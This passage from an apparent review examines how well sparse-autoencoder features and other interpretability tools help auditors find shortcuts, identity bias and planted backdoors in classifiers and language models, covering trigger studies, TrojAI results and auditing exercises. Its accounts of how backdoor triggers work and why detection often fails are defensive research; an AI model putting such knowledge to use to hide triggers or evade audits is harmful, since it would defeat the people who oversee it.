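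### Saving time and finding shortcuts

Explanations may still be worth having if they save time. In a simulated SOC, Rastogi and colleagues compared basic explanations with ones adapted to the analyst's role and the urgency of the alert. The average time per alert was 4.1 minutes with the basic explanations and 3.3 minutes with the adapted ones. This is weak evidence, because their short account doesn't report how many people took part or how accurate their decisions were. Both groups also had explanations, so the study compares formats and can't show how analysts would do without explanations.

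Attributions also contain information about which fields matter, even though they are unstable. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used one set of SHAP scores to decide which inputs to discard, then trained new detectors on the rest. They removed about 85% of the inputs, and F1 typically fell by 0.7 percentage points. Standard input-reduction methods removed about 81% with a similar drop in F1.

Explanations are probably most useful to an auditor for finding shortcuts that come from quirks of the dataset. Suppose every attack in the training data came from one test machine, and its packets all carried an unusual value in some minor field. A detector could score almost perfectly by checking that value, and test data from the same collection would not reveal the problem. If an attribution ranked that field highest for attack after attack, an auditor would have good reason to suspect it. Nadeem and colleagues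 demonstrate how the designers of a network attack detector can use explanations to find and remove such misleading features. They also show cases where an explanation could lead the designers to a wrong conclusion.

An auditor can test whether a detector relies on a shortcut by changing the suspicious value in real attacks and rerunning the detector, which takes a few minutes. If the detector stops raising alarms, it was relying on the shortcut. If the alarms continue, it doesn't depend on that value alone, though it may still be using another field that carries the same information.

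## Can named features expose shortcuts and bias in a classifier?

Named features have exposed shortcuts in text classifiers, including some that an auditor might not have thought to test. In several cases, a simpler method found the same shortcut or probably would have. When the auditor already knows which concept to look for, named features have generally done no better than ordinary probes.

### A detector rebuilt from labelled features

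The fullest example is Dugan and colleagues' detector of AI-written text. They first trained Google's Gemma 2 2B to tell human text from AI text. They then trained SAEs on its activations at four layers, had a language model label the features, and discarded every feature whose label scored below 0.7. They used the remaining features as inputs to a new, much simpler classifier.

A language model tested each label by using it to predict how strongly the feature was active on each of 50 passages. The label's score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means the label was no help. In the detector for general text, 16,893 of the 29,489 features with a positive score passed the threshold.

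The new classifier takes each feature's greatest strength anywhere in the document, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

probability of AI = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In a version with a stricter label threshold of 0.85, the features active on one human-written peer review added 0.42 towards "AI" and 4.02 towards "human". The constant b was −0.51, so the score was 0.42 − 4.02 − 0.51 = −4.11, which gives "AI" a probability of about 2%. The largest contributions towards "human" were 0.36 each, from first-person pronouns and from mentions of figures and tables. A reviewer accused of using AI could dispute individual contributions, which is hard to do with only the final score.

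The table gives F1 scores for detectors trained on COLING, a collection of text from humans and 41 language models. The feature-based versions use the 0.7 threshold. RAID is a separate benchmark.

| Detector | Familiar text | New text (COLING) | New text (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural detector | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Features of that detector | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Features of ordinary Gemma, SAEs adapted to the task | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
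| Features of ordinary Gemma, standard SAEs | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Counts of punctuation, grammar and similar | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Rebuilding the detector from its own features lowered its score by about one point on familiar text. The rebuilt version also reproduced the original's weakness on the new COLING text, which is what an auditor would want from a faithful explanation. Features taken from Gemma before it became a detector did much better on that text, but they form a different detector, so they reveal little about the original. The COLING text was only partly new, because scientific papers and Wikipedia articles appear in both the training and test collections.

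Even the second row describes a replacement for the original detector. Dugan and colleagues ablate a feature by leaving it out of the new classifier's sum. That gives the feature's exact effect on the new score, but the original network may use the same pattern differently. An auditor of a detector already in use would have to ablate the feature inside the original network too, or persuade the operator to switch to the rebuilt version.

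### Do the labels predict what an edit will do?

If a feature's label is right, removing what it describes from the text should change the classifier's score about as much as ablating the feature does. Dugan and colleagues tested this on two collections, one of general text and one of peer reviews, using 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each. They selected up to 50 active features per document and had a language model rewrite the document to remove one of them, based on the feature's description.

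The correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.36 to 0.62 on general text, depending on the version of the detector, and from 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews. The changes went in the same direction for 60–81% of features on general text and 89–99% on peer reviews. Predictions were also more accurate when the labels scored higher. In one peer-review detector that used only labels scoring above 0.7, the correlation was 0.78 for the lowest-scoring group of features and 0.87 for the highest. The result on general text was weaker partly because many of the common features there responded to full stops and sentence boundaries, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning.

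Ablating a feature and rewriting the text can produce highly correlated changes that differ in size. Ablating one feature for first-person pronouns raised the AI score of peer reviews by an average of 0.05, but rewriting the reviews to remove those pronouns raised it by 0.46. The rewrites also disturbed other features, and text rewritten by a language model may look more like AI text regardless of the edit. An auditor repeating the test could have the language model make an unrelated edit of similar length, then subtract the resulting change in score.

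In a separate experiment, language models rewrote AI text to make the detector misclassify it. A model given the list of active features did this better than one given only general advice, which suggests that the lists cover much of what the detector relies on.

The threshold of 0.7 still lets through labels that are too broad. In an informal check of some of the features, Dugan and colleagues asked language models to turn each label into a search pattern, then compared the pattern's matches with the feature's activity. About half the labels matched almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.995. The rest were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a label might mention only "Tom" when the feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". Search patterns can check only labels about wording, which are probably the easiest to get right.

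An imprecise label can mislead an auditor about an individual document. In one AI document, an answer by Llama 3 about a newborn's blood tests, a single feature contributed 2.10 to the final score of 2.14. Its label described filler phrases that AI models use "when declining personal questions", but here the feature was active on words such as "Please note that", in an answer that did offer a diagnosis. Without that feature, the estimated probability that AI wrote the answer would have fallen from 89% to about 51%. An auditor who trusted the label might have looked for refusals and missed the stock phrase.

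### Why the peer reviews were so easy to detect

Every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained on peer reviews was nearly perfect on reviews from the same source. Even the one that used only counts of punctuation, grammar and similar details had an F1 score of 0.996 on GPT-4o's reviews. The researchers suspected that something in the data made the task too easy, and examined the features to find out what. The table lists some of the strongest features. The last column shows how much each one moved the detector's score on average, and a positive number means it moved the score towards AI.

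| Feature label, shortened | Human reviews | AI reviews | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more detail (GPT-4o) | 1,400 | 79,922 | +1.00 |
| Double colons after bold headings (GPT-4o) | 11 | 54,293 | +0.67 |
| The word "thorough" (Llama) | 9,606 | 79,708 | +0.99 |
| Opening square bracket of a list (Llama) | 7 | 22,541 | +0.61 |
| "See", pointing the reader elsewhere (human) | 42,744 | 755 | −0.84 |
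| Closing parenthesis, then a full stop (human) | 45,779 | 30 | −0.75 |

A rule that labeled a review AI-written whenever the double-colon feature was active would be right 99.98% of the time in this collection. It would catch at most 56% of GPT-4o's reviews, since another feature was active on 96,612 of them. The detector must therefore have combined the double-colon feature with other cues.

Whether this counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of judgement. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk is fair evidence if it appears consistently in AI text across many settings. GPT-4o might use double colons generally, or only because of the instructions it received for this dataset. The square bracket looks more like an accident of how the reviews were stored, because reviewers have little reason to open a list with a bracket, as programmers do. Dugan and colleagues had added bold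 headings to both human and AI reviews, expecting this to weaken any formatting cues, but a cue about bold headings was still among the strongest.

An auditor could easily have found that something was wrong without using any features, by testing the detector on reviews from a language model not represented in its training data. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the neural detector trained on Llama's reviews caught all of Llama's but only 34% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The detector trained on GPT-4o's reviews caught 97% of Gemini's, so this test reveals some narrow detectors but not others.

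It would also leave the cause unexplained. Counterfactual edits would identify the double colons only if the auditor thought of changing them. But the auditor could count short strings of characters in the two sets of reviews, which takes a few minutes and no access to the model. A string found in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 AI reviews would stand out. Deleting it from some of GPT-4o's reviews and adding it to some human ones would then show whether the detector used it.

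The strongest cue for GPT-4o was its tendency to ask authors for more detail. Features have a clearer advantage here because the cue has no fixed wording, so counting characters would not have found it. With features, auditors also don't have to think of the right thing to count. In the general collection, for example, a feature for link placeholders such as "URL_0" moved one version's score towards "human" by an average of 0.95. The placeholders appear to be left over from data preparation, and few auditors would include them in a test suite.

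### Ranking features by errors or by toxicity

An auditor of a moderation model usually has a list of its mistakes and wants to know what they have in common. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer for this. The user chooses a predicted category and a true one, and the tool ranks features by how often that combination occurs in the texts that activate them. In their news classifier, for example, a user can find the features that accompany science and technology texts misclassified as business. A moderation auditor could use the same controls to examine wrongful removals and missed abuse separately.

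The five PhD students in the pilot gave SAEfarer an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Some of them found features with high error rates where the errors seemed reasonable. Because they saw only short snippets, they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. They also had trouble reproducing some features' behaviour with their own text. Kerrigan and colleagues explain that a snippet pasted into the tool may not activate the feature again, because the original activation can depend on words outside the snippet.

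The ranking counts any activation, however weak, and weak activations tend to fit a feature's label less well than strong ones. For example, a feature for the Space Shuttle was also weakly active on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. If most of the errors linked to a feature come from texts like that one, its label will mislead the auditor. Kerrigan and colleagues also note that the ranking shows only correlation, so a feature near the top may accompany the errors without causing them.

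With so many features, some will also have high error rates by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of texts and 1,000 of its features are active on only five texts each. For any one of these features, the chance that the classifier is wrong on at least three of the five texts is about 0.9%. About nine features would therefore have error rates of 60% or more by chance, and they would be at or near the top of the list. The auditor can avoid most of these by ranking features on half of the texts and checking the top-ranked ones on the other half.

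The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* ranks features by how much more often they are active in toxic texts than in clean ones, then flags any text that activates one of the top-ranked features. In English, very few features were enough, and using up to ten improved performance only a little. The method kept about 99% of its performance when it chose features using a tenth of the labelled examples.

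This way of choosing features could build a bias into the classifier. Suppose a feature for religious groups is active on 30% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones, while a feature for threats is active on 15% of toxic texts and no clean ones. The religious feature has the larger gap, 20 points against 15, so the method would choose it first, and the classifier would flag harmless comments that mention a religion. In this case the labels could help, because an auditor who read them could remove that feature before anyone used the classifier.

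Half of the test texts were also toxic, which makes the rule look more precise than it would be on most sites. A rule that caught 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones would have an F1 score of 0.90 on such a test. On a site where 2% of comments are toxic, only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

### Identity terms

*UNMASK* (2026) provides more direct evidence about bias. Its method searches a text classifier for shortcuts and then tests whether the classifier uses them. On Civil Comments, the method selected ten patterns. Six contained identity terms from the dataset's own list, such as "Muslim" and "black", and a seventh concerned gender. Both classifiers tested, based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, relied on all ten patterns in each of three training runs. For three patterns made up of religious, racial and ethnic terms, removal lowered the predicted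 probability by 43 to 52 percentage points.

Part of a drop in score like that may be justified. Deleting "immigrants" from "I hate immigrants" removes the target of the hatred along with the identity term, so a good classifier should also give a lower score. Comparing scores for paired sentences that swap one group for another isolates the bias better, because both sentences still have a target.

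An auditor with a list of identity terms could probably have found the first seven patterns by testing paired sentences. The other three are more interesting because the dataset's list of identity groups would not have suggested them. One of the three concerned interjections, which were not enough to change the BERT classifier's predictions on their own but contributed in combination with other cues. An auditor who varied one cue at a time could have missed this pattern.

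Neither Dugan and colleagues, Kerrigan and colleagues, nor the Qwen team compared features with paired sentences as ways to find bias. A fair comparison would use a classifier with several planted biases, some about identity terms and some about dialect or writing style, and count how many an auditor finds with each method in the same number of hours.

Features may also help auditors check an attempt to fix a bias. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) examined a toxicity classifier called Toxic-BERT, using a final layer simplified to draw on fewer neurons. Many of the words associated with its five most important neurons referred to identity groups. In a version that developers had adjusted to reduce this bias, many of the words that counted as evidence against toxicity were identity terms. The correction had apparently gone too far, and such a model might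 pass abusive comments because they name a group.

An auditor who tested the adjusted model only on harmless sentences might have concluded that the fix worked. Adding identity terms to hateful sentences would have revealed the new problem, but the auditor would have needed a reason to try it. The bias was also much harder to see without the simplification, because with the ordinary final layer only 7.5% of the words for Toxic-BERT's ten most important neurons referred to identity groups.

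### Shortcuts the auditor doesn't know about

Tests of whether features can remove a bias often start with a bias the researchers already know about. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a standard test that uses short professional biographies. The researchers train a classifier to predict a person's profession from a biased set of biographies, so that it learns to rely on gender. They then train a probe to recognise gender, use the probe to find the features that carry it, and ablate those features to see whether the classifier improves. This is a reasonable test of repairing a bias but a poor test of discovering one, because the researchers must know that gender is the problem before they start looking for features.

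Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared known and unknown shortcuts. They studied image classifiers, using explanation methods that predate the use of SAEs on language models. They trained some models to rely on a planted cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). Adding the cue to an image from another class made these faulty models switch to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for sound models.

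They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that the model might rely on a planted cue. These are the median ratings for faulty models:

| Explanation | Not warned of the cue | Warned of the cue |
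|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat less enthusiastic about the faulty models, but only those who were both warned and shown concept scores rejected them. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on a concept that the user supplies, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. The highlights often marked the hospital tag even in models that didn't use it, which could lead an auditor to report a shortcut that didn't exist.

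Auditors don't have to supply the concept for an SAE feature, so these results are only indirect evidence against SAE features. But Adebayo and colleagues found that when an image did not contain the tag or the stripes, explanations of the faulty model's decision gave little sign of the problem. SAE features have a similar limitation, because a feature for a rare cue is inactive on texts without the cue, and an auditor who examines only those texts won't find the feature.

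*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some explanations of this kind may reveal unknown shortcuts. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from models that have a shortcut with those from models that don't. An auditor usually has only one model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

### Features compared with ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts in a model, a classifier built on them (an SAE probe) should need less data and cope better with noise than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising ungrammatical sentences or text written by ChatGPT. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of a set of ordinary methods. They then added SAE probes to the set and checked whether the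 results on test data improved.

With plenty of data, the results became very slightly worse. SAE probes also brought no average gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They did no better than a standard probe when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on unfamiliar data. In one case, a feature for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but dropped to 0.64 on French translations because it was completely inactive on the French phrase. A moderation auditor who found an "insult" feature in English could wrongly assume that it also detects insults in other languages.

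Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, got a similar result on a task closer to moderation. They used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. Ordinary probes did better, and the team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the results are not fully independent.

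The AI-text detector's results on new text seem to contradict this, since features of ordinary Gemma scored 0.92 on the new COLING text and the neural detector scored only 0.75. But Dugan and colleagues made the neural detector by retraining all of Gemma, so it isn't an ordinary probe. They suspect that Gemma already distinguished AI text before the retraining. If so, a simple probe on the same activations might have done just as well without an SAE. Neither their comparison nor the toxicity test in *Qwen-Scope* included such a probe.

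*Position* accepts that SAEs may be worse for known concepts but argues that this isn't their main purpose. In the tasks where they lost to probes, a person supplied the concept and the method had to detect it. An audit for unknown bias requires the method to find the concept, and the paper gives auditing as an example of using SAEs to find concepts that bias a model's output.

Kantamneni and colleagues used features to find flaws in two datasets. In a collection of human and ChatGPT text, a feature that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to notice that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. When they then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. In a standard grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text led them to sentences wrongly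 marked as correct. An ordinary probe also picked out such sentences, though the feature was more accurate on them. In both cases, the researchers checked the probe only after using the feature to find the flaw, so it is hard to know whether they would have noticed it with the probe alone.

The researchers also tried using the feature names to remove shortcuts. A language model read the labels of the eight most useful features for a task and ranked them by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked features. On unfamiliar data, this raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another but did not help on a third. The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost on unfamiliar data. Some labels would have misled anyone doing this by hand. For example, one feature recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific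 authors".

In principle, SAE features still have one advantage over a probe. A probe trained to predict a moderation model's mistakes gives the auditor a single direction, which may mix identity terms, quoted speech and stray punctuation. An SAE can list these separately and estimate how much each one matters. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and add that public tools for labelling SAE features already exist, but they did not test whether the separate features or the tools help people find more faults.

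## Can named features find a backdoor?

Researchers have found internal features that detect a backdoor's trigger almost perfectly, but they already knew the trigger when they looked. The methods with the best record on unknown backdoors either search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour or look for oddities in the model's weights, and neither approach depends on named features.

Backdoors are still the strongest case for examining a model's internals, because ordinary inputs don't reveal them and the chance of guessing a three-token trigger is negligible. But whatever produces the hidden behaviour must be stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, which are the same whether or not the input contains the trigger.

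Sparse autoencoders are applied to a model's activations, not its weights. If none of the auditor's texts contains the trigger, the activations may carry no trace of it, and a feature list built from them can miss the backdoor just as a behavioural test can.

### Detection, recovery and localisation

Suppose a moderation model approves any insult that contains a certain odd string. Detection means establishing that the model has a backdoor, which is enough for a platform to reject it. Trigger recovery means finding the string, so that the platform can block it and search for earlier posts that contain it. Localisation means finding the part of the model that causes the "harmless" verdict when the string is present, which matters if the platform wants to repair the model instead of replacing it.

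A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other two. The best evidence on features concerns localisation, but an auditor with a newly delivered model usually needs detection.

### Features for a known trigger

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with backdoors designed to be harmless. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

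The researchers knew the exact triggers and what they did. Earlier studies of the same models had traced how the French trigger works in the eight-billion-parameter version. Attention combines the trigger words at the position of the last one. The signal then travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, and the final layer turns it into French. The researchers therefore knew to look for features at the last token of the trigger.

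They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the output of attention, and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. For each feature, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 documents like those in the model's training data. The translation requests helped exclude features that simply represent translation into French.

They then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. In one test, they ablated up to ten high-scoring features on triggered prompts. In the other, called steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without the trigger, to see whether the model changed language anyway. These are the best results from several SAEs at one layer of the larger model:

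| Trigger | Source of the features | F1 for detecting the trigger | Language switches with steering | Fall in switches after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
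| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Every row includes a feature that separates triggered text from the rest almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream features had much influence. In one attention SAE with a perfect detector, ablating the top features left the model switching to French 100% of the time, up from 97%. An auditor who removed that detector to fix the backdoor would have left the backdoor working.

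Stopping the behaviour was also easier than starting it. In one residual-stream SAE, ablation reduced switches to German from 92% to zero, but no feature could make the model write German without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training text.

The results also depended on the type of SAE. A second design also detected the French trigger perfectly at this layer, but steering with its features produced French only 2% of the time, and ablating them reduced switching by at most 6 points. An auditor who tried only that design might have concluded that no feature controlled the French backdoor.

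An SAE can disable a backdoor by accident. With two of the residual-stream SAEs, replacing the activations with their reconstruction stopped the model from switching to French before the researchers ablated anything. They therefore counted an ablation result only if the model still switched at least half the time with the reconstruction in place. Without this check, an auditor could credit a feature with an effect caused by reconstruction error.

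Estimates of influence can also mislead. A standard gradient-based estimate ranked the best French feature at the final layer among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts, but ablating it along with two others raised the rate of French from 71% to 77%. The feature apparently reflected the model's choice of French and did little to cause it.

### Looking without the trigger

Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without the triggers, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. Some features still detected the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German at the same layer. But the researchers found those features by running prompts that contained the triggers. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't have used this method to pick them out from thousands of others.

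An auditor who steers a model by strengthening each feature in turn may see strange behaviour even if the model has no backdoor. In the SAEs trained without the trigger, strengthening one feature made the model continue 91% of clean prompts in French, and strengthening another made it continue 93% in German. A bilingual model needs features for French anyway, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. Similarly, a moderation model might pass almost any insult when an auditor strengthens a feature for friendly conversation.

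The better a feature detects a rare trigger, the harder it is to label, because it is active on less ordinary text. The best feature in one of the residual-stream SAEs had an F1 score of 0.9989. With 5,000 triggered prompts, that score allows at most about 11 false activations in roughly 100 million tokens of ordinary documents. This feature would be active about once in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used for labelling, so it would probably get no label. An auditor could instead list the features that are almost never active, but without the trigger they would have little evidence of what any of them detects.

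An SAE may also fail to learn a feature for a rare trigger. The median score for detecting the French trigger at this layer was 0.32 when triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the SAEs' training text, and rose to 1.00 when the researchers increased the share to about 1%. But an auditor can add triggered examples only after finding the trigger.

Features found with one trigger might help an auditor search for others, although the researchers did not test this. In the larger model, the same feature detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers where the researchers could make the comparison. In the smaller model, with one billion parameters, this happened in none of 10 layers.

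### Recovering triggers from image classifiers

Earlier experiments on image classifiers tested trigger recovery more directly. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave one classifier 12 trojans, or backdoors. A small picture pasted into a photo triggered four of them, a change in visual style triggered another four, and an everyday object triggered the rest. For example, the classifier tended to label photos containing a fork as "cicada".

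Nine tools generated images meant to reveal what the classifier associated with each wrong answer. The researchers showed the images to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine combined, and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single tool, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, and none of the tools worked on the style trojans. The combination did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

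The task was easier than a real audit, because the tools started from the wrong answer the trojan was designed to produce and the participants had a short list of possible triggers. Casper and colleagues also point out that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find.

Two of the tools visualized the ten internal neurons that most raised the score for the wrong answer. They helped people less than visualizing the output for that answer. The researchers think this is because a trigger usually involves a pattern across many neurons, and because some of the chosen neurons had little to do with the trigger. SAEs are designed to address the first problem, but they don't remove the second, since a wrong answer may depend on many features unrelated to the trigger.

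The researchers also tested 16 input attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger. Most of the methods struggled to mark the trigger better than a program that only finds edges.

A follow-up competition used the same classifier and included four more trojans, whose secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified only one. Style trojans remained very hard to recover.

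TextCAVs, one of the two perfect entries, is the closest of these methods to named features, but it starts from the names instead of adding them afterwards. A language model lists words related to the classifier's categories, and TextCAVs turns each word into a direction in the classifier's activations. It then estimates how much a small push in that direction would raise the score for the suspicious category, and does the same for a clean classifier. It ranks highest the concepts that matter much more to the suspect classifier than to the clean one.

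This is evidence that named concepts can help recover an unknown trigger. But TextCAVs can find only concepts that a person or a language model has listed, and a meaningless string of characters in a post or a file is harder to list than "potted plant". The method also used a clean classifier for comparison, and a platform that buys a finished moderation model may not have one. The other perfect entry generated images and did not need a list of names.

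### Comparing a clean model with a compromised one

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, set up a contest in which one team produced pairs of models and another had to identify the compromised model in each pair. In the first round, the compromised image classifier labelled pictures as trucks when they had a small red triangle in the corner. On ordinary pictures, its accuracy differed from the clean classifier's by an average of only 0.4%.

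| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the pictures | 58% |
| Comparing internal features with a crosscoder | 9 of 15 |
| Input attribution | 11 of 15 |
| Searching for internal changes that alter the output | 43% |
| Making small, calculated changes to the pictures | 82% |
| The same changes, but only to trucks, after a hint | 100% |

A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns one set of features for two models, so an auditor can look for features that matter more in one of them. Getting 9 of 15 right is hardly evidence that the comparison worked, because guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 30% of the time. It would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time.

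The most successful method calculated small changes to each picture that would increase the classifier's error, then compared how badly the two classifiers did. It detected the backdoor but did not recover the triangle. The methods transferred poorly to language models, where the auditors generally needed hints about the hidden behaviour.

Having a pair made detection easier because the auditors knew that exactly one of the models was compromised. A platform that receives an update from a supplier could similarly compare it with the previous version, but only if the platform had good reason to trust that version.

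### What worked in TrojAI

The largest test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), covers image classifiers, text models, malware detectors and language models. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen.

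Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches the programme settled on, looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has others to compare them with, but its performance can vary greatly. A detector trained to distinguish the weights of clean and backdoored models reached an AUC of 0.96 in one object-detection round, but no version of it exceeded 0.56 in a later one.

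Trigger inversion starts with a suspicious output and adjusts an input until the model reliably produces that output, then checks whether an unusually small change was enough. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme. Its best AUC was 0.95 on text sentiment classifiers, 0.99 on Android malware detectors and 0.71 on detectors of malicious network traffic. It takes a lot of computing and relies on the trigger being small and consistent.

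For language models, a team led from Purdue University searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, each word of the planted response strongly predicts the next, so supplying the first word can bring out the rest even without the trigger. The auditor can therefore try every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, which takes far fewer attempts than trying every possible trigger. The method had an AUC of 1.00 in the programme's test. It would not work directly on a moderation classifier that outputs only a score, because there is no planted response to find.

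Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion relied on named features, but TrojAI researchers tried SAEs in a separate experiment. They compared a clean question-answering model with a backdoored one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The SAEs learned readable features, such as ones for quantities and music. The researchers then checked whether the trigger changed which features were active on neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as years and city names. In several layers, the trigger seemed to make a larger difference in the backdoored model than in the clean one, but so did the harmless word "talkative". The researchers could not conclude that the SAEs had learned a feature for the backdoor.

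The researchers tested only one backdoored model, so the result doesn't show that SAEs can't learn such features. They also looked for the trigger's effect on neutral words, whereas Antoun and colleagues looked at the trigger itself. The TrojAI comparison would therefore have missed a feature active only on "playfully".

Ordinary probes did well once the trigger was known. Reese and colleagues trained them on examples with and without the triggers in 40 language models. At the best layer for each trigger, the median AUC was 0.993.

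The programme also tried to describe recovered triggers in words. One of its teams entered the image competition with FEUD, a tool that generated a picture of the suspected trigger, wrote a caption for it and used the caption to refine the picture. After seeing the results, 92% of participants recognised the clownfish trigger, but only 3% recognised the apple, far below chance. The apple's caption was readable but described someone holding a blue and green object, which apparently led people away from the right answer.

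High scores in TrojAI don't guarantee similar results elsewhere. The researchers took four detectors that had perfect scores and tested them on 12 language models whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was roughly equal to random guessing. The language models were also fairly small by current standards and had fixed strings as triggers. Reese and colleagues warn that traditional detection methods can't handle today's largest models or triggers such as an abstract topic or the context of a conversation.

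False alarms were a problem throughout. Some clean models had "natural trojans", shortcuts learned in ordinary training that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. If a moderation auditor finds a feature that makes the model pass insults containing a football club's name, someone may have planted a backdoor, or the training data may have contained many friendly comments about the club. The platform needs to fix the fault in either case, but the feature alone is not evidence of sabotage.

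### When no suspicious feature turns up

How much an auditor can infer from an unsuccessful search depends on how often the search would find a backdoor that was really there. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the search, d the chance that the search finds one if it exists, and f the chance of a false alarm on a clean model. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor is

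p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, and the search wrongly flags 10% of models that don't have one. If the search finds 95% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 0.3%. If it finds only 20% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

Reading the labels of features active on ordinary text is probably much closer to the second case, because the trigger may have no feature or an unlabeled one. None of these studies measured how often auditors find an unknown backdoor by reading SAE feature labels, so there is no good figure for d. Better tools could raise d, but Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved that, under a standard hardness assumption, some backdoors are computationally infeasible to detect from a model's parameters.

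An auditor who finds nothing can fairly report that none of the features examined looked like a trigger detector on the texts tested, which is a much weaker claim than that the model has no backdoor. Trigger inversion, where it suits the model, is a better use of the first few days. It also matters who trained the model and on what data, and Reese and colleagues recommend combining such checks with filtering and monitoring after deployment.

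Features become more useful once behavioural tests have confirmed a trigger, such as an odd string from the training data. The auditor can then look for features that the string activates, ablate them to see which control the verdict, and search old posts for other strings that activate the same features.

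## Do auditors find more hidden behaviour when they have interpretability tools?

Interpretability tools sometimes help auditors find more hidden behaviour, but named features have added little so far. In the largest comparison, the best prompting tool raised an AI investigator's success rate by more than half, while sparse autoencoder (SAE) features made little difference. Features gave no measurable help in finding behaviour that nobody had planted.

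### How an exercise measures uplift

In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a fault in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Some investigators get a tool and others don't, which gives the tool's uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The comparison is fair only if both groups have the same amount of time and the same ordinary ways of questioning the model.

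Human investigators are hard to recruit, and they can't search the same model again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the planted objective in a 2025 exercise by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. With so few teams, one lucky guess can change the result, so most recent exercises use AI agents that can repeat a search many times.

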